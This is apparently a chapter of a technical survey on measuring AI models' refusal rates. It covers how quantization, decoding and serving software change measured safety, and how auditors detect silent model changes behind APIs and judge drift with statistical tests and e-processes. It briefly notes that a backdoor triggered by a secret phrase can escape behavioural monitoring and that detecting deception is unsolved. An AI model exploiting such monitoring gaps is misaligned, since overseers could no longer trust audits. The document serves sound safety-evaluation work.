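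The first sum is the effect of people moving between models, and the second is the effect of the models' scores changing. Both can be large even if $R$ doesn't move. Suppose that two API models refuse 90% and 50% of harmful requests and have equal use. A year later they refuse 80% and 40%, but the stricter one now has 75% of use. The population's refusal rate is 70% in both years. The shift in use contributed

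$$0.25 \times 85 - 0.25 \times 45 = +10$$

points, and the change in behaviour contributed −10. A report that gave only the total would miss that both models had become more compliant.

For fixed files on a hub, the second sum should be close to zero, and a value far from zero points to a problem with the test. A file published between the two surveys has no earlier score, so the surveyor can use its current score for both years, which puts its entire effect in the first sum. A change in how the hub counts downloads also affects the first sum, so both years' weights must follow the same counting rule.

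The split between shifts in use and changes in behaviour also depends on whether the surveyor treats each file or each lineage as a unit. If everyone replaces a strict model with a derivative that refuses ten percentage points less often, a surveyor who counts files would attribute the whole fall to a shift in use. One who counts lineages would attribute it to a change in behaviour, because the lineage's share of use has not changed.

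Shares also don't measure total use. Hugging Face's *agent usage*, a dataset on how AI agents use the hub, comes with a warning that a falling share doesn't necessarily mean falling use. If models refuse 70% of 1,000 harmful requests in one year and 80% of 3,000 in the next, the refusal rate improves, but the number of harmful requests they don't refuse doubles from 300 to 600.

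## How quantization, decoding settings and serving software change measured safety

A model's refusal rate can vary with the file, software and settings people use to run it. A usage-weighted refusal rate leaves out this variation because it uses only one score for each model. A surveyor therefore has to work out how much of a difference in refusal rates comes from the model and how much from how people ran it.

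### From a model's name to its answer

Two people who send the same harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B may not be running quite the same model, because one may have the parameters Meta published and the other a compressed copy.

Before a request reaches the model, a prompt template adds markers that show where the user's words begin and end. Programs differ in how they handle this step. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) kept the parameters fixed and routed the prompts through LangChain, a popular toolkit with its own prompt handling. Scores on tests of knowledge and social bias changed by an average of 4.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B, but only 0.2 for Gemma 3 1B.

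Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the system prompt also matters, mainly because it changes a model's response bias. Decoding settings determine how the program uses the model's probabilities to choose words. The inference software, which does the calculations, may process several requests in a batch and may run on any of several kinds of chip. An API provider chooses most of this for its customers and may add filters. The serving configuration is everything in this chain except the parameters.

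### How quantization works

Developers usually publish a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers. A model with eight billion parameters then takes up about 16 gigabytes, which is too much for many laptops. Storing the parameters at 4 bits reduces this to four or five gigabytes.

A quantization program divides the parameters into small groups and rounds each parameter to the nearest of a few permitted values. Four bits allow 16 values. If a group's parameters lie between −0.8 and 0.7, the permitted values can be 0.1 apart, and a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. A single large parameter can make the rounding much coarser for the rest of its group. If the group also contains a parameter of 7.0, the permitted values have to be about 1.0 apart to reach it, and 0.234 becomes 0.

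GGUF files are made for the inference program llama.cpp and tools built on it, such as Ollama. The file name normally shows the precision. Q8_0 means about eight bits per parameter, Q4_K_M nearly five, and Q2_K about three. Files with a K in the name store some parts of the model more precisely than others.

AWQ and GPTQ usually store each parameter in 4 bits and use calibration texts to limit the errors this causes. AWQ runs the texts through the model to find the parameters that multiply the largest internal signals, where rounding errors do the most harm, and rescales those parameters so they lose less precision. GPTQ rounds each layer a few parameters at a time and adjusts the ones it hasn't yet rounded to cancel the error in the layer's output. Both methods try to preserve what the model does on the calibration texts. If those texts contain no harmful requests, nothing in the procedure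 checks whether the model still refuses such requests.

### An audit of 51 combinations

Developers often check that a compressed copy still writes well and assume that it is still safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 51 combinations of model and format: six baselines and 45 more heavily compressed copies, 34 in GGUF and 11 in AWQ or GPTQ. Each baseline was a model's 16-bit version or, if that was missing, its most precise copy.

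Kadadekar calls a copy a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate falls by at least ten percentage points while its quality improves or stays within two points of the baseline. Nine copies met this definition. The quality measure in the table is BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
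| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A tenth copy, Mistral 7B in Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality limit, and its refusal rate fell by 11.4 points. Seven of the nine hidden dangers were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. Two more of those 11, both copies of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

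These losses are probably not sampling noise. They are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each copy answered 220 prompts. If so, even the smallest loss in the table is more than twice its standard error. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, and all ten copies stayed in the same categories.

The exact sizes of the changes depend on the scoring rule. By the main judge model's labels, the largest change for a GPTQ copy was 51 points instead of 68, and no Q3_K_S copy changed by more than 8.2 points. The Llama copy in that format would therefore fall below the ten-point threshold. Part of the gap between formats may also be due to software, because the GGUF copies come from the llama.cpp software family and the AWQ and GPTQ copies from Hugging Face's.

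The largest models in the audit had about seven billion parameters, and Kadadekar doesn't extend the result to bigger ones. Even for small models, the audit gives a surveyor no way to predict which copies will lose their refusals without testing refusal directly. In each of the 36 pairs of quality and safety measures Kadadekar compared, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

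### Quantization that leaves refusal intact

In the same audit, no GGUF copy at Q4_K_M or above changed its refusal rate by more than three points, according to the judge's labels. However, Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies on other grounds.

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, used bitsandbytes, a software library with its own rounding method. These are the shares of 313 harmful prompts that four ordinary models refused:

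| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 35.1% | 40.3% |

All four refused slightly more at 4 bits than at 16. Each figure has a standard error of up to about three points, so these increases could be chance, but a loss as large as that of the Llama 3.2 copies would be obvious. "4-bit" is therefore too coarse a category for a survey, since the quantization method and the model matter as much as the number of bits.

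A stable average can also hide many changes in individual answers. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines a serving setting that doesn't change the model file. While a model writes, the software keeps intermediate results in a memory called the KV cache, and it can round those results to save space. Rounding the cache to 4 bits lowered Mistral-7B's refusal rate on 520 harmful prompts only slightly, from 63.1% to 61.9%. But the model answered 15.2% of the prompts it had previously refused, or about 50 prompts, and refused about 44 that it had previously answered.

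When quantized to 3 bits, DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell from 93.8% to 47.7%, while Gemma-2-9B's stayed above 98%. At 2 bits, Gemma's fell to 8.1%, so testing only at 3 bits could have made Gemma seem immune.

### Temperature and repeated answers

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At temperature 1 it draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities.

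In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its five answers at a given temperature did not all get the same label. On average, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

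More flipping does not mean less refusal. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers, perhaps because more of the answers were incoherent. Many flips were between refusal and partial help. Across all temperatures, 24.9% of prompts flipped, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal.

Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt when temperatures vary. That is good advice for learning how a model treats a particular request, but in a population survey with a fixed budget, it is usually better to use the extra answers on new prompts, because flips in opposite directions tend to cancel in the average.

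Repetition matters more if users try again after a refusal. At least one of the 20 answers was fully compliant for 454 combinations of prompt and model, about 13% of the total. In the median case among those 454, a user could expect to need two attempts to get a fully compliant answer. A survey could measure this by reporting the share of harmful prompts that a model complies with at least once in five tries.

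In some models, decoding settings change average measured safety. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Q-resafe* that harmful requests succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 0.3% of the time in a baseline test. With the temperature at 0.95, the success rate was 29.8% for the original model and 42.4% for a 4-bit AWQ copy. Quantization therefore added 12.6 points at the same temperature. Comparing the copy's 42.4% with the 0.3% baseline would wrongly attribute about 42 points to quantization, when most of the other 29.5 points come from decoding.

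### Why greedy decoding can give different answers

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but a model can still give different answers to the same prompt because computers round the results of their arithmetic, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001.

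A graphics chip splits long sums into parts and adds them in whatever order is fastest, which can depend on the software, the chip and the number of other requests in the batch. A different order can slightly change how the result is rounded, which is usually harmless. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, that change can decide which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer can be completely different.

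In Larsen's study, the five greedy answers were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 occurred because the judge gave different labels to identical text.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of one software component, the attention backend, which calculates how each token draws on earlier ones. Changing the backend altered Qwen3-8B's greedy answers to 55% of maths problems, compared with under 1% when Verma reran the same backend. Accuracy changed much less, from 90.2% to 92.6%. In about half of the altered answers, the first difference came after more than 220 characters. If answers to harmful prompts diverge similarly late, many of the differences would come too late to turn a refusal into compliance, because models usually refuse in their opening words.

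Verma also found that one answer generated with greedy decoding changed when the prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone. Repeated runs did not reproduce the change in that model, so the example shows only that batching can alter an answer.

### The program and its defaults

Changing the serving software can move safety scores by several points. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared six serving programs, including vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama, running each model with the same prompts, decoding settings and hardware. On JailbreakBench, which tests whether adversarial prompts can get harmful answers, the attack success rate against DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all attacks in every program.

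The benchmark has only 100 harmful requests, so 8.9 points is about nine requests. It is also the gap between the highest and lowest of six results, which exaggerates the typical difference. Still, if a surveyor changed programs between two rounds, a shift of that size in one model could easily be mistaken for a real change in safety.

Pape and colleagues looked for the causes using maths and science tests, where the largest gap was 16.6 points. Much of that gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised Llama's maths score by 8.3 points. Ollama also penalised repeated words, and turning that off raised DeepSeek's score by 11.7 points. Switching to a different graphics chip changed maths scores by about one point or less, and processing four prompts at once changed them by about half a point or less. These results show which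 layers to standardise first, though the same defaults may not explain the differences in jailbreak success.

Default settings vary a lot. These are the ones that Masoudian and colleagues found for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Software | Temperature | Repetition penalty | Maximum answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 0.6 | none | 20 tokens |
| vLLM | 1.0 | none | 16 tokens |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 1.1 | no limit |

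A 16-token output limit could make a refusal test unreliable. An answer that opens with a sentence of sympathy would stop before the model had either refused or helped, so the judge would have to guess which it was going to do.

Masoudian and colleagues tested three models of about one billion parameters on six benchmarks, using five frameworks and four sets of decoding settings. Scores varied between frameworks under default settings, and about 39% of that variance remained under greedy decoding with matched settings. The rest came from random sampling and differences in defaults, so a surveyor could avoid most of it by fixing the settings. This split is approximate because the sources of variance interact. The benchmarks covered knowledge and social bias but not refusal.

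Published scores rarely come with enough detail to correct for differences in quantization, decoding settings and serving software. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 recent conference papers whose authors ran open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 that released no code, only 36% named the inference software. Trends in refusal rates compiled from old papers may therefore partly reflect changes in which inference software researchers used.

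### One model name, many providers

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025 using data from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to providers. Of 29 providers, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices for popular models were mostly close to official prices, but speed, reliability and maximum conversation length varied widely.

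Li and colleagues list changes that customers may not be able to see. A provider might quantize or fine-tune the model, add a safety layer, rewrite prompts, change the decoding defaults or send requests to a related model. Li and colleagues did not test safety, and several of them work for the company behind AI Ping.

Some providers reported success but returned an empty answer when a request had failed, which could distort a refusal survey. A judge might count the empty answer as a refusal, or at least as harmless, and a provider with frequent faults would then look safe. Surveyors should resend such requests and report persistent failures separately.

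Routing adds further variation. Li and colleagues calculate that sending Qwen3-32B requests to cheaper providers cut costs by 37.8%, so customers have good reason to use a router. A customer who never changes the model name may get different providers, and perhaps different refusal rates, from one day to the next.

### Measurement error or a real change?

A configuration change can cause a measurement error or a real change in the population, depending on whom it affects. If a surveyor switches to 4-bit copies to save money while users stay with 16-bit files, any resulting fall in refusals is a measurement error. If users switch, the fall is real for them, even though the developer's original model hasn't changed. The same distinction applies to an update to Ollama's defaults, which may affect only the surveyor's computer or reach millions of users.

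A surveyor can still misjudge the cause of a real change in configuration. Suppose a strict model and a lenient model each account for half of all use, and each is available in 16-bit and 4-bit versions. Over a year, many users switch to the 4-bit versions because they run on cheaper computers.

| File | Refusal rate | Share of use, year 1 | Share of use, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 16-bit | 90% | 40% | 20% |
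| Strict, 4-bit | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Lenient, 16-bit | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Lenient, 4-bit | 45% | 10% | 30% |
| **Population refusal rate** | | **67.5%** | **62.5%** |

The population's refusal rate falls by five points. A surveyor who counted each file as a separate model would attribute the whole fall to a shift in use. Because the files that lost users refuse 70% of harmful requests on average and those that gained users refuse 57.5%, it would look as if people were abandoning models for refusing too much.

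Users selected for small files, not for lower refusal, which was a side effect. Both 16-bit files lost half their share and both 4-bit copies tripled theirs, so refusal rate made no difference to growth within each format.

The two explanations also lead to different forecasts. If people are avoiding refusals, the refusal rate could keep falling as they move from the strict model to the lenient one. If they only want smaller files, the rate will stop falling at 57.5%, when everyone has a 4-bit copy, and a quantization method that preserved refusals would raise it again.

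### Testing each model in two configurations

To separate these effects, a surveyor can group each model with its compressed copies and measure it twice, once in a standard configuration that stays fixed from year to year and once in the configuration that people use. Let $w_i$ be model $i$'s share of use, $s_i$ its refusal rate in the standard configuration and $u_i$ its refusal rate as people run it. The population's refusal rate is then

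$$R = \sum_i w_i u_i = \sum_i w_i s_i + \sum_i w_i (u_i - s_i).$$

The first sum depends on which models people use, and the second depends on how they run them. In the example, the first sum is 70% in both years. The second goes from −2.5 points to −7.5 points, so configuration accounts for the entire fall.

A reasonable standard configuration uses the developer's original model file and prompt template, no system prompt, greedy decoding and one prompt at a time. It also fixes the serving software, its version and the type of chip, and sets an output limit high enough for the model to finish. The configuration need not match how people use models, because its purpose is to make scores from different years comparable.

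The in-use configuration is harder to define because every model has many, but a surveyor can draw one at random. For a downloadable model, the surveyor picks a file from the group with probability proportional to its downloads and runs it in the program it was made for, with that program's defaults. For a hosted model, the surveyor picks a provider with probability proportional to the tokens it serves. A single draw is weak evidence about any one model, but the average over hundreds of models is a fair estimate for the population. The defaults stand in for the system prompts and settings that people choose, which surveyors can rarely see.

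Both tests should use the same prompts. If $b$ of $n$ prompts change from refusal to compliance and $c$ change the other way, the refusal rate falls by $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

For Mistral-7B with the 4-bit cache, $b$ is about 50, $c$ is about 44 and $n$ is 520. The fall is 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9, so there is no good evidence that the average changed. If each condition had used a separate set of 520 prompts, the standard error would have been about three points.

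The surveyor can avoid doubling the cost of testing by running the second test on only a random subsample of models. If the surveyor runs the standard test on 500 models and the in-use test on 100 of them, and the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 15 points across models, the standard error of the average gap is 1.5 points. That figure assumes the surveyor draws the 100 models in proportion to their use. The surveyor should not pick models by guessing which ones quantization has damaged, since Kadadekar's audit shows how unreliable such guesses can be.

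The standard configuration will eventually have to change, because old software can't run every new model. When upgrading, the surveyor should test the reference panel on both the old and new versions. The panel needs to include models that are sensitive to software changes. Serving software barely affected the jailbreak resistance of Llama 3.1 8B but changed DeepSeek's by nine points, so a panel made up of models like Llama could miss such a problem.

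For every score, the surveyor should record the exact model file and its precision, the serving software and its version, the hardware, the template and the decoding settings. For hosted models, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, model name, date and all API settings. For routers, they also recommend recording which provider handled each request and whether the router could switch to another.

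Models available only through an API have no fixed standard configuration. The surveyor can keep the prompts and visible settings constant, but needs other methods to tell whether the provider has changed the model or another part of the system.

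## Detecting a change in a model served through an API

When an API model's refusal rate falls between two surveys, it is rarely clear from the provider's documents whether the model changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to match an API response to the safety evaluation of the model that produced it. DeepSeek, for example, has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times.

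Outsiders therefore have to infer changes in a model from its answers. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use, which may discourage outside testing.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Detecting a change in a model served through an API is a two-sample problem in statistics. The surveyor collects two sets of answers to the same prompts, under the same visible settings, and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. If one set dates from last month, the test shows whether the service has changed. If one set comes from a reference copy (the published parameters running on the surveyor's own computer), the test shows whether the provider serves what the developer released. A good test has a low false-alarm rate, usually 5%, and high power, the probability of detecting a real difference.

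Counting identical answers doesn't work, because a model may never write the same paragraph twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure partial overlap instead:

1. They ask for continuations of 25 short Wikipedia fragments in five languages, at temperature 1, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each source.
2. They score the similarity of each pair of answers to the same prompt with a string kernel, a rule for comparing two texts. Their kernel counts the positions at which both answers have the same token.
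3. They combine the scores into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets.
4. They compute a p-value for this distance, for example by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two sets.

Suppose that two reference answers match at 20% of positions on average, two API answers at 24%, and one of each at 18%. The distance is

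$$0.20 + 0.24 - 2 \times 0.18 = 0.08.$$

If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations with five Llama and Mistral models, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized versions and versions watermarked with a hidden statistical pattern in their text. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

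Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The results are now weak evidence of what the same companies serve today. Passing was also weak evidence that an endpoint matched Meta's version, since Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test despite disclosing that it used quantization.

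### Fewer requests, different access

A provider hiding a substitution could look for repeated prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that makes this harder by sending each prompt only once and using prompts from real conversations. The reference copy writes 100 answers to each prompt. The test scores these answers and the API's answer by how far down the reference copy's list of likely next tokens their words tend to fall, then finds the percentile of the API's score among the 100. If the models are the same, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they cluster near the top, the API model is choosing words to which the reference copy assigns low probability.

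Zhu and colleagues replaced a varying share of API answers with answers from a compressed copy of the model. Averaged over all shares from zero to 100%, their rank-based test had a power of 0.39 against a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.21 for the MMD test. Both tests missed most 8-bit copies. The rank-based test was also less sensitive to trivial formatting differences. One provider omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The MMD test flagged that provider's Mistral endpoint in every trial, but in only about a fifth of trials after the space was restored.

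The drawback is that the surveyor needs a reference copy of the model, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that needs only the API's output. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even at temperature 0, rounding and other variation in the provider's system make the API return sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model can make it return the same one every time. If one token were clearly the most likely, the API would keep returning it after a small change to the model's parameters.

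To find border inputs, the surveyor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose first output token varies between repeats. The surveyor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline.

| Method | What the surveyor needs besides the API | Answers per check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Earlier answers or a reference copy | About 250, up to 50 tokens each | Providers can recognise repeated prompts |
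| Rank-based uniformity test | A reference copy that shows token probabilities | 100, up to 30 tokens each | Can't test closed models |
| B3IT | Earlier answers to border inputs | 15, one token each | Some endpoints have no known border inputs |

B3IT is far cheaper than competing methods. On a benchmark of small changes to nine models, it scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best version of Gao and colleagues' test reached 88%, for $67 a year. An earlier method by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, which they used to track 189 endpoints, performs about as well as B3IT but needs token probabilities that many APIs don't provide.

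In daily checks over 23 days, B3IT detected lasting changes at eight of 53 live endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Most of the 53 endpoints were low-priced, so the rate may not hold for the whole market. If it did, a refusal score measured once a year would often describe a model that customers could no longer reach.

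### Has a safety trait changed?

All three methods are designed to detect any change, and most of the changes they find may be unrelated to safety. B3IT often detects a single step of fine-tuning, which might not change a model's refusal rate.

A test on ordinary prompts can also miss a safety change. Suppose a provider adds a filter that blocks requests about weapons. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests rises, but its continuations of Wikipedia articles and its answers to one-token prompts stay the same. A surveyor can use B3IT as a low-cost way to decide when to run a full refusal test, but still has to run that test regularly when B3IT finds nothing.

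*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) tests directly for a change in a chosen behaviour. A program scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and the test compares the old model's scores with the new model's. The wording can change completely without causing an alarm if the scores have the same distribution. To monitor refusals, the program could give a refusal 1 and any other answer 0.

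The surveyor can also set a tolerance, so that only changes above a certain size count. Richter and colleagues measure the size of a change with a neural network, in units that have no everyday meaning, so they set the tolerance by comparison. In one experiment, they used the difference that changing Llama 3 8B's decoding settings made to its toxicity scores. They then fine-tuned the model on five sets of unrelated tasks. All five versions became more toxic, and the test detected every change at that tolerance. One version, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

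In another experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training, saving ten checkpoints of each during the process. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered Llama checkpoints almost 80% of the time, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

An alarm doesn't show whether behaviour got better or worse, so the surveyor must also compare the average scores. The test can miss a change confined to a few rare prompts, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase. It also depends on how well the score measures the trait. Richter and colleagues say that measuring deception is still an open problem, so the test is much more ready to detect changes in refusal than in deception.

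### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison. If a surveyor runs 52 independent weekly tests on a model that never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%.$$

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common type of dashboard that recalculates a rolling average after every new score and runs a z-test, which measures how many standard errors the average is from its baseline. With a 5% threshold, the dashboard raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams of scores for assistant answers and 67% of those for summaries.

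The surveyor could make the threshold stricter, but would need to know the number of checks in advance. An e-process removes that need by treating the evidence as winnings from a running bet against "no change".

Suppose a model used to refuse 80% of a large pool of harmful prompts, and the surveyor suspects that the rate has fallen to 60%. The surveyor starts with an imaginary dollar and draws prompts at random. A refusal multiplies the money by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.20 = 2. If nothing has changed, the expected multiplier is

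$$0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 2 = 1,$$

so the bet is fair. If the rate really is 60%, the money typically grows by about 11% per answer and reaches $20 after about thirty answers.

The surveyor raises an alarm when the bet reaches $20. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet that starts with $1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler could stop at $20 and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is $1/\alpha$. This limit on false alarms holds however often the surveyor checks, so the surveyor can check after each answer, stop early or continue next month. On the streams where the z-test did badly, Li's e-process raised false alarms 3% of the time.

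*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses bets of this kind and points out that a fixed guess can be poor. In the example, if the refusal rate had fallen to 75% instead of 60%, the money would typically shrink by about 4% per answer, and the surveyor would probably never notice the fall. To avoid this, the surveyor can keep revising the guess, using only earlier answers to set each bet. Richter and colleagues do this with a small neural network, which learns from past scores how the two models differ and sets the bet on the next batch.

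An e-process can miss a change, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of stability. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) simulated a provider that secretly sent 30% of requests to another model. The e-process needed about 28 queries on average to detect this when the other model was a different size from the same family, and 68 when it was a distinct model. When only the temperature differed, the e-process raised an alarm within 200 queries less than 1% of the time.

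### Watching for months

A single bet is slow to detect a change if the model has stayed the same for a long time. In the refusal example, the money typically shrinks by about 9% per answer while nothing changes, so after 100 answers about a hundredth of a cent is left. If the refusal rate then falls to 60%, the bet needs about 116 more answers to reach $20, compared with about 30 if the rate had fallen at the start.

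An e-detector solves this by adding a new dollar before every answer. If $M_{t-1}$ is the total so far, the next total is

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1}) \times \text{multiplier}.$$

Recent bets can now raise an alarm about a recent change, even if the old bets did badly. The guarantee is weaker, though, because an e-detector will eventually raise a false alarm. With a threshold of $1,000, the first false alarm comes after at least 1,000 answers on average.

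Both methods assume that the surveyor knows the old refusal rate exactly. If it was really 77% instead of 80%, the bet in the example gains nearly 4% per answer on average even if the model hasn't changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the baseline from a separate set of earlier examples. The paper proves that the false-alarm guarantee holds as that set grows very large, and in its experiments 30 examples were enough. Its monitors also adapt what they measure as text arrives. On three datasets, one of them from an AI note-taker in a clinic, they found changes faster than fixed monitors did. A surveyor who wants a consistent record of refusal should still fix that measure in advance, but could run an adaptive monitor alongside it to catch unexpected changes.

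*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes alarms of this general kind for refusal and other scores from real conversations. Normally only the provider has those conversations, and refusals could fall just because users started asking for different things, a possibility that fixed prompts rule out.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that already monitors live endpoints. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests, compares the answers with a baseline and adds the result to the evidence from earlier checks. In controlled trials, it detected a switch to a new model, a compressed copy or different serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

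In November 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at nearly every check of DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint and none at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. DeepInfra probably wasn't replacing the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues warn that a provider may spread requests over different hardware and software, which makes the endpoint's behavior vary all the time. A surveyor should average such an endpoint's refusal rate over many hours instead of treating each alarm as a new model. Some alarms have a specific cause. When the monitor flagged Parasail, another provider, in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

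### When the judge changes

The judge model may also sit behind an API, and an unannounced update to it could shift every model's score on the same day.

Li's solution is a set of anchors, which are old answers with fixed human scores. The current judge rescores one anchor after every few new answers, and an e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. A change in the tested system can't affect this gap, because the anchor answers never change. A second e-process, which raises the main alarm, tracks the scores of new answers. Li attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or soon enough after the main alarm, and to the tested system otherwise.

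Li tried this with two real changes to a Gemini judge, using 200 anchors and rescoring one after every fifth answer. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.5 Flash made the scores slightly more generous. The anchors detected the change in all 60 runs with assistant answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries. A conventional detector that Li had carefully calibrated on unchanged streams detected it 8% of the time with assistant answers and 40% with summaries.

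The second change was a stricter scoring prompt, which is a harder test because lower scores look like a decline in the system. When the rule allowed up to 300 extra items for the change to show in the anchor scores, it wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 10 of 120 runs with assistant answers and in none with summaries. The method can fail with too few anchors. In a simulated change with 50 anchors, one rescored after every twentieth answer, the rule made the same error in 98 of 120 runs.

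The rule also attributes the change to the judge when both the judge and the model have changed, so a real decline in the model can go unnoticed until somebody recalibrates the judge. If people's idea of a good answer shifts, the old human scores become a poor standard. That is probably less of a problem for refusal than for qualities such as helpfulness.

In a population survey, rerunning the reference panel's old checkpoints tests everything from the serving software to the judge, while rescoring the anchors, which are saved answers, tests only the judge. If the panel's refusal rate falls but the anchors' scores stay the same, the surveyor should look for a change in the software or settings. If both fall, the judge is the likelier cause, and the surveyor can rescore last year's saved answers with the new judge to make the two years comparable. A surveyor can avoid silent updates to the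 judge by running an open-weight judge on their own hardware with fixed software.

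## Separating selection from changes introduced in copying

When this year's models refuse less than last year's, developers may have built more of the new models on parent models that rarely refuse, or the new models may refuse less than their parents. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, divides the total change exactly between these two causes.

### The Price equation

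The surveyor starts with a set of parent models and counts each one once. Parent $i$ has a trait value $z_i$, such as its refusal rate, and a success $w_i$, here its number of derivatives. Its derivatives have an average trait value of $z_i + \Delta z_i$, where $\Delta z_i$ is the copying change. E and a bar both mean an average over the parents.

The derivatives' average, $\bar{z}'$, is the sum of their trait values divided by their number. Since each parent contributes $w_i$ derivatives,

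$$\bar{w}\,\bar{z}' = E(wz) + E(w\,\Delta z).$$

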